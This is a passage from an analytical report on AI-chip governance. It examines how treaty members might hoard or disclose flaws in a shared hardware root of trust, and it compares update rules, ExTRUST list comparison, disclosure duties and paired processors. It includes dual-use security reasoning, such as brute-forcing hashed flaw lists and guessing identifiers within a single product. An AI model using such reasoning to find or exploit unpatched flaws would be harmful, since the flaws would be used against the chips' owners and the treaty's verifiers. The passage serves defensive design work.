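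The most important difference between Taiko and a treaty is who the likely attackers are. Taiko encrypts an emergency patch until it takes effect, and only council members can read it beforehand. This works well when the likely attackers are outsiders, but in a treaty, the members holding the decryption keys would include the intelligence services most likely to use the flaw.

### Version 8 under four update rules

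Suppose version 7 expires on 31 March. B reports the flaw and submits version 8 on 1 March, and C signs it on 11 March. A may be slow, finishing its review and signing on 30 May, or it may be determined never to sign. Under every rule except the first, any two blocs can extend version 7. The third and fourth rules apply only to updates that two blocs have labelled as repairs.

| Rule | If A is slow | If A never agrees | New opening for abuse |
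|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign; chips lock when firmware expires | Flaw open until 31 March; all chips locked until 30 May | Flaw open until 31 March; all chips stay locked | A can demand concessions before each expiry date |
| All three must sign; any two can extend the old version | Flaw open until 30 May | Flaw open for as long as B and C extend version 7 | Two blocs can refuse to extend, or secretly extend old rules for themselves |
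| Two can sign a repair; it takes effect after 14 days unless one bloc objects | Patch available on 25 March | A objects; flaw open for as long as B and C extend version 7 | B and C can get code past A before A has finished checking it |
| Two can sign a repair; it takes effect at once, but chips drop to fallback rules after 90 days unless all three ratify | Patch available on 11 March; A ratifies it on 30 May | Patch available on 11 March; chips limited to small computations from 9 June | B and C can run code of their choice on A's chips for up to 90 days |

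Only the fourth rule gets the patch past a determined veto. But A can't extend version 7 alone, so on 31 March, even if it is honest, it must either install code it hasn't finished reviewing or let its chips lock. The rule could allow A to stay on version 7 until it finished its review, as long as its attestations showed which version it was running. B and C would then have their patch, but A could go on using the flaw to hide a forbidden training run.

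## Ways to make hoarding less attractive

No update rule can fix a flaw that only one government knows about. In the earlier model, A would report its flaw sooner if it knew that B had found the same one, but neither government can ask the other without revealing something about what it has found.

### Comparing secret lists

Reinhold and colleagues designed ExTRUST to let governments compare their lists of secret flaws and learn which ones another government also has, without revealing the rest.

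The comparison works only if two governments describe the same flaw identically. Reinhold and colleagues therefore leave out free text and build an identifier from the type of flaw, the product, and the name of the function, or named block of code, that contains it. Public catalogues list about 2⁹ types and 2¹⁹ products. If function names consist of up to three English words, there are about 2⁵³ possible names and so about 2⁸¹ possible identifiers, a 25-digit number. A more detailed identifier would be harder to guess, but two governments would be more likely to describe the same flaw differently and miss the match.

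Their prototype stored a hash of each identifier on a blockchain, and every government held a full copy. Any government could look for matching hashes at any time. But it could also hash every plausible identifier and look for the results in its copy, which would eventually reveal the other governments' lists. The search would run entirely on its own computers, so nobody else would notice. A slower hash function would delay such a search but not prevent it.

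The final design uses secure multi-party computation, a method that lets several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs secret from one another. A run works as follows:

1. The governments agree on a list length. Each fills the empty places on its list with random entries, so that nobody can tell how many flaws it has.
2. Each government attaches two random numbers to every entry, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
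3. The governments' computers jointly merge and sort the encrypted lists, which puts identical identifiers side by side, and compare neighbouring entries.
4. For each entry, the computation publishes one of the two numbers, in shuffled order. Only the government that chose a number knows what it means.

If A and B have both entered the flaw in version 7, each learns that another government has it, but not which one. C learns nothing about the flaw. The secrecy holds even if all but one of the governments cheat, and no government can test guesses against the lists on its own, because every guess requires a joint run.

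Reinhold and colleagues rejected a faster method, which would have compared the lists inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, because governments would have to trust the country that made the hardware. Even a jointly governed root of trust might not be trustworthy enough for the comparison, because the flaws on the lists could be flaws in that device.

The estimated running times, in minutes, are:

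| Maximum flaws per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The estimates come from timing a random calculation of the same size, so a working system might be somewhat faster or slower. Even eight hours would be acceptable if governments ran the comparison once a week.

### Guessing the flaws in a single product

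Identifiers are much easier to guess when every flaw is in the same product, and if the source code is public, anyone can list its functions. Suppose the shared root of trust has 500 functions and 20 types of flaw are plausible, which gives only 10,000 possible identifiers. A could submit them all in ten runs of 1,000 entries, which would take about eight hours with five states. A would then know which functions contained the flaws that other governments had entered, and what type of mistake to look for. Its engineers could probably find many of the flaws quickly.

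ExTRUST has a partial defence, because a government cannot withdraw an entry after submitting it. A could not replace one set of guesses with the next, so its list would grow to 10,000 entries. B and C would see that somebody wanted a very long list, but they would not know who it was.

A's guesses would also match B's real flaws. B might then report those flaws, believing that A already had them, which would at least lead to patches. But if B expected A to guess, it would probably not enter any flaws worth finding.

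A cap on new entries would help most. If each government could add only 20 a year, A could test just 0.2% of the identifiers annually. The cap would have to rise if AI searches regularly found more than 20 real flaws a year.

The governments could also require proof that each entry was a real flaw. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) shows how someone can prove that they know a flaw in a public program without revealing it. The software it describes turns the program into a logical circuit that accepts only an input that triggers a flaw. The person then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have such an input without disclosing it. The paper tests the method on old versions of three programs, including the version of OpenSSL that contained Heartbleed.

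The software was not designed for ExTRUST, and somebody would have to tie each proof to the identifier the government entered. It looks for memory errors and leaks of private data, so it would not cover flaws like Fabricked or BadFuse. Every government would also learn from a valid proof that version 7 had a flaw of a certain kind, and they would all start looking for it.

### After the comparison

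A state can leave its best flaws off the list it submits to ExTRUST, and ExTRUST doesn't force it to report a flaw after a match. Publishing matching identifiers to everyone would make disclosure automatic, but governments would then enter even fewer of their flaws.

Finding no match could prolong secrecy. If a run convinced A that B didn't have the flaw, A's wait in the starting example would rise from 5.2 years to 6.1. A could also repeat the comparison every week and keep the flaw until a match appeared, though relying on this would be unwise because B can leave flaws off its list too. ExTRUST therefore seems most useful for moderately valuable flaws, which governments would like to keep but could bear to lose.

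### A duty to disclose

A treaty could instead oblige governments to report every flaw they found in the shared chip. Existing international rules are much weaker. In 2015 a United Nations expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour online, including a general commitment to handle flaws responsibly. *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (Benincasa, 2026) notes that the commitment sets no deadlines and does not address flaws that governments keep for spying or war.

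Schulze's *Quo Vadis Cyber Arms Control?* (2019) sketches a more ambitious system. Governments would review a flaw under their national procedures, then take it to an international body of member states and security experts. The body would either tell the maker or keep the flaw for its members' exclusive use. Schulze hopes governments would join because members could protect their own systems before anyone else or use the flaw to attack outsiders. A government that broke the rules would lose access to the information.

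This arrangement suits allies better than rivals. If A, B and C kept a flaw in version 7 among themselves, each could use it to cheat and none could rely on the others' attestations. Cutting off a violator would also be a mistake, because the other blocs need the flaws in its chips fixed. But one part of the idea, a common office, would be useful because the blocs would need it to all receive each report at the same time.

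Schulze recognises several obstacles. Governments are reluctant to share the most useful flaws they know of, even with close allies. Another committee would delay patches, and hackers would have good reason to attack an office that stores details of unpatched flaws.

Schulze also proposes treating flaws as pollution from the software industry. An authority would set a yearly limit on the flaws in each company's products, perhaps 100, and a company that exceeded it would have to buy permits. The scheme would not directly reduce a government's hoard, because it covers only companies. A shared root of trust would also have only one maker, with nobody to trade permits with. The maker could instead pay a fee for each flaw to fund bounties, but the fee would discourage it from looking for flaws. In *A Sketch of an International Vulnerability Equities Process*, a post on his blog Percepticon, Schulze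 said he was doubtful about the incentives but thought the ideas might at least help build confidence between states.

Any duty to disclose is hard to verify, and Schulze concedes that his proposals do not solve this. Inspectors cannot count known flaws the way they count missiles, because a flaw is a piece of knowledge. Benincasa points out that verification would require unprecedented access to national networks, which would look much like espionage and would expose weaknesses in the host's own defences. Even that access could not show that none of A's engineers had noticed the mistake in version 7.

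Other states might still discover a violation. Schulze notes that after an attack, investigators can easily tell whether it used a flaw unknown to the maker, although they may not know who was responsible. Such an investigation would help if A attacked B's data centres, but not if A used the flaw only on its own machines. In the second case, B and C would have to rely on defectors, leaks and their own spies.

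Even a small chance of exposure could make A report sooner if the penalty were large. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the others discover A's secret, and that the penalty is twice D, the damage B could do with the flaw in a year. The expected penalty is 0.1D a year, so A should report once the chance that B has the flaw reaches V/D − 0.1 instead of V/D. In the starting example, this cuts the wait from 5.2 years to 2.9. The penalty would help little if V equals D, since A would report after 38 years instead of never. The treaty would also need an amnesty or an anonymous channel, or A would incriminate itself by reporting a flaw it had kept secret for years.

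### Fewer flaws to find

A simpler device with fewer flaws would make hoarding riskier. Suppose B has found ten of the shared chip's flaws at random. If the chip has 1,000 flaws, the chance that B's ten include the one A is keeping is 1%. If the chip has 20, the chance is 50%, and in the starting example A should report at once. But A would also find it harder to replace a lost flaw, so it might guard the one it has more closely.

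Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source projects such as Caliptra and OpenTitan, or on seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved by computer that its code meets its specification. Such a proof, called formal verification, covers every possible input, not just those somebody tests. Formal verification might also speed up patches, because if B sent a proof with version 8, A's engineers could check it by machine and would have less excuse for a long review.

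A proof can't correct a bad specification, so proving that AMD's code correctly applied its weak signature-checking function would not have revealed EntrySign. Aarne and Petrie also think formal verification suits firmware and chip logic much better than the enclosure that protects them from tampering.

A bloc that refused to publish its design could still offer some evidence that the design meets a public specification. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to prove this while keeping the system secret, and they have built a prototype. The other blocs would still have to confirm that the chips in use matched the system in the proof, and outside researchers could not check the implementation for mistakes themselves.

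Security specialists have long argued, mostly from experience, that secrecy does more harm than good. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, tested the argument with a game-theoretic model in which each hacker chooses a system to examine. Good hackers report what they find, while bad ones exploit or sell it and tend to expect a larger reward. Hackers incur a cost only when they examine a closed system. Their chance of finding a flaw first depends on skill, which has the same distribution in both groups.

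Only hackers who expect a large reward will pay to examine a closed system, so bad hackers make up a larger share of those who do. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad one is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. They calculate that when a fifth of hackers are bad, between 6 and 4,303 hackers would be enough, depending on the other assumptions. The largest number applies when good and bad hackers have very similar motives, skill matters a lot and closed systems are expensive to examine.

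The proof also works only if at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If everybody faced a small cost, the result might fail with a very large number of hackers, though Park and Park expect it to hold in realistic cases.

For a shared root of trust, the case for openness is probably stronger than in the model. All three governments would have the design because their engineers must review it, so secrecy would keep out academics but not intelligence services. Intel's undocumented mechanism, for example, put off Schlüter and colleagues. But an open design could still favour intelligence services. If they employed four fifths of the people studying the chip, they might well find most of its flaws first. They may also be more skilled than the outsiders, which the model rules out. The model also stops when somebody finds a flaw, so it doesn't cover the possibility that A blocks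 the patch.

Joint bounties could attract more outsiders to search for flaws. Benincasa explains that software makers once paid little or nothing for reports, and that bounties gave independent researchers a legitimate way to earn money from flaws. Governments mostly keep flaws for strategic reasons, so a bounty would not tempt A's intelligence service, but it could lead an outsider to report the flaw A is hiding sooner. Aarne and Petrie also propose giving researchers randomly chosen devices to attack.

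Outsiders might still be too slow to prevent a forbidden training run. A's flaw would have a 79% chance of lasting the four months A needs if outsiders found half of the remaining flaws each year, and a 46% chance if they found 90%. An anonymous bounty might do more good as a discreet way for governments to hand over old flaws.

Researchers might hesitate to report a flaw to a fund run by three governments that could all exploit it. They could first use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the flaw is real without describing it, as *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) recommends for flaws in blockchain programs. The hardware maker could then prepare a team to write the patch before anyone received the details.

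All three blocs could also use AI to search each firmware version for flaws before installing it. Any backlog of unpatched flaws would be less dangerous in firmware that nobody was using yet.

Comparing the results would give a rough estimate of how many flaws remained. If A reports *a* flaws, B reports *b*, and *m* of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/m*. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. With 12 flaws from A, 10 from B and 8 in common, the estimate is 15, of which the blocs have found 14. But if A hides three of the four flaws that only it found, the estimate falls to about 11, which is also the number on the two lists combined, so the search looks complete. Using similar AI models would also make the estimate too low, even if both blocs reported everything, because the models would tend to miss the same flaws.

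### Two roots that must agree

Aarne and Petrie's paired design would make a single flaw less useful, because two rival blocs' processors must agree or the device locks. Suppose A and B make the processors and C wants to cheat. If C has a 30% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each processor, and the flaws are independent, it has a 9% chance of knowing one in both. C would also have to make both processors produce the same false answer.

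In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) built a cryptographic device from 120 security chips. It divides each secret key among a group of chips, and an attacker who controls all but one of them still can't recover the key. If each chip has a probability e of being faulty or malicious, independently of the others, a group of k chips is secure with probability 1 − eᵏ. Adding chips then improves security much faster than it raises the cost.

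The paired processors share a specification, which weakens this protection. If C also had a 5% chance of knowing a usable flaw in that specification, its chance of being able to cheat would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09, or about 14%. The makers might also have planted backdoors in their own processors. If A had done so, it would need a flaw only in B's processor, which would bring its chance back to at least 30%.

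Both blocs must also trust the circuit that compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures made by different blocs. The circuit might be simple enough to verify formally, but a flaw in it could defeat both processors at once.

They also suggest that A could make the enclosures for B's chips, and B the enclosures for A's. A would then gain nothing by hiding a flaw in the enclosures it makes, since only B could use it to cheat. They doubt this would work for the processors, because A could use a deliberate flaw to restrict B's chips.

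Aarne and Petrie give an example in which a second processor raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which they think governments could accept. A worse problem is that pairing processors makes the chips easier to shut down, because an attacker can lock the device by making either processor give a wrong answer. If each processor independently has a 30% chance of a suitable flaw, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them has such a flaw.

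Using two processors would also double the code to patch. If each processor needed four updates a year and all three blocs had to sign each update, they would have to produce 24 signatures a year instead of 12. If each signature had a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them did would fall from 89% to 79%. A could refuse to sign a patch for either processor. If the flaw were in the common specification, A could also sign B's new firmware promptly and then take a year to write its own. B could not install the new firmware in the meantime, because the two processors' outputs might then differ, which would lock the device.

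Letting each bloc patch its own processor without the others' signatures would remove some of these vetoes. B could fix a programming mistake in its processor at once, and if B added a backdoor, A's processor would still have to agree with the result. But A could leave a known flaw in its own processor indefinitely, and the device's security would then depend on B's processor alone.
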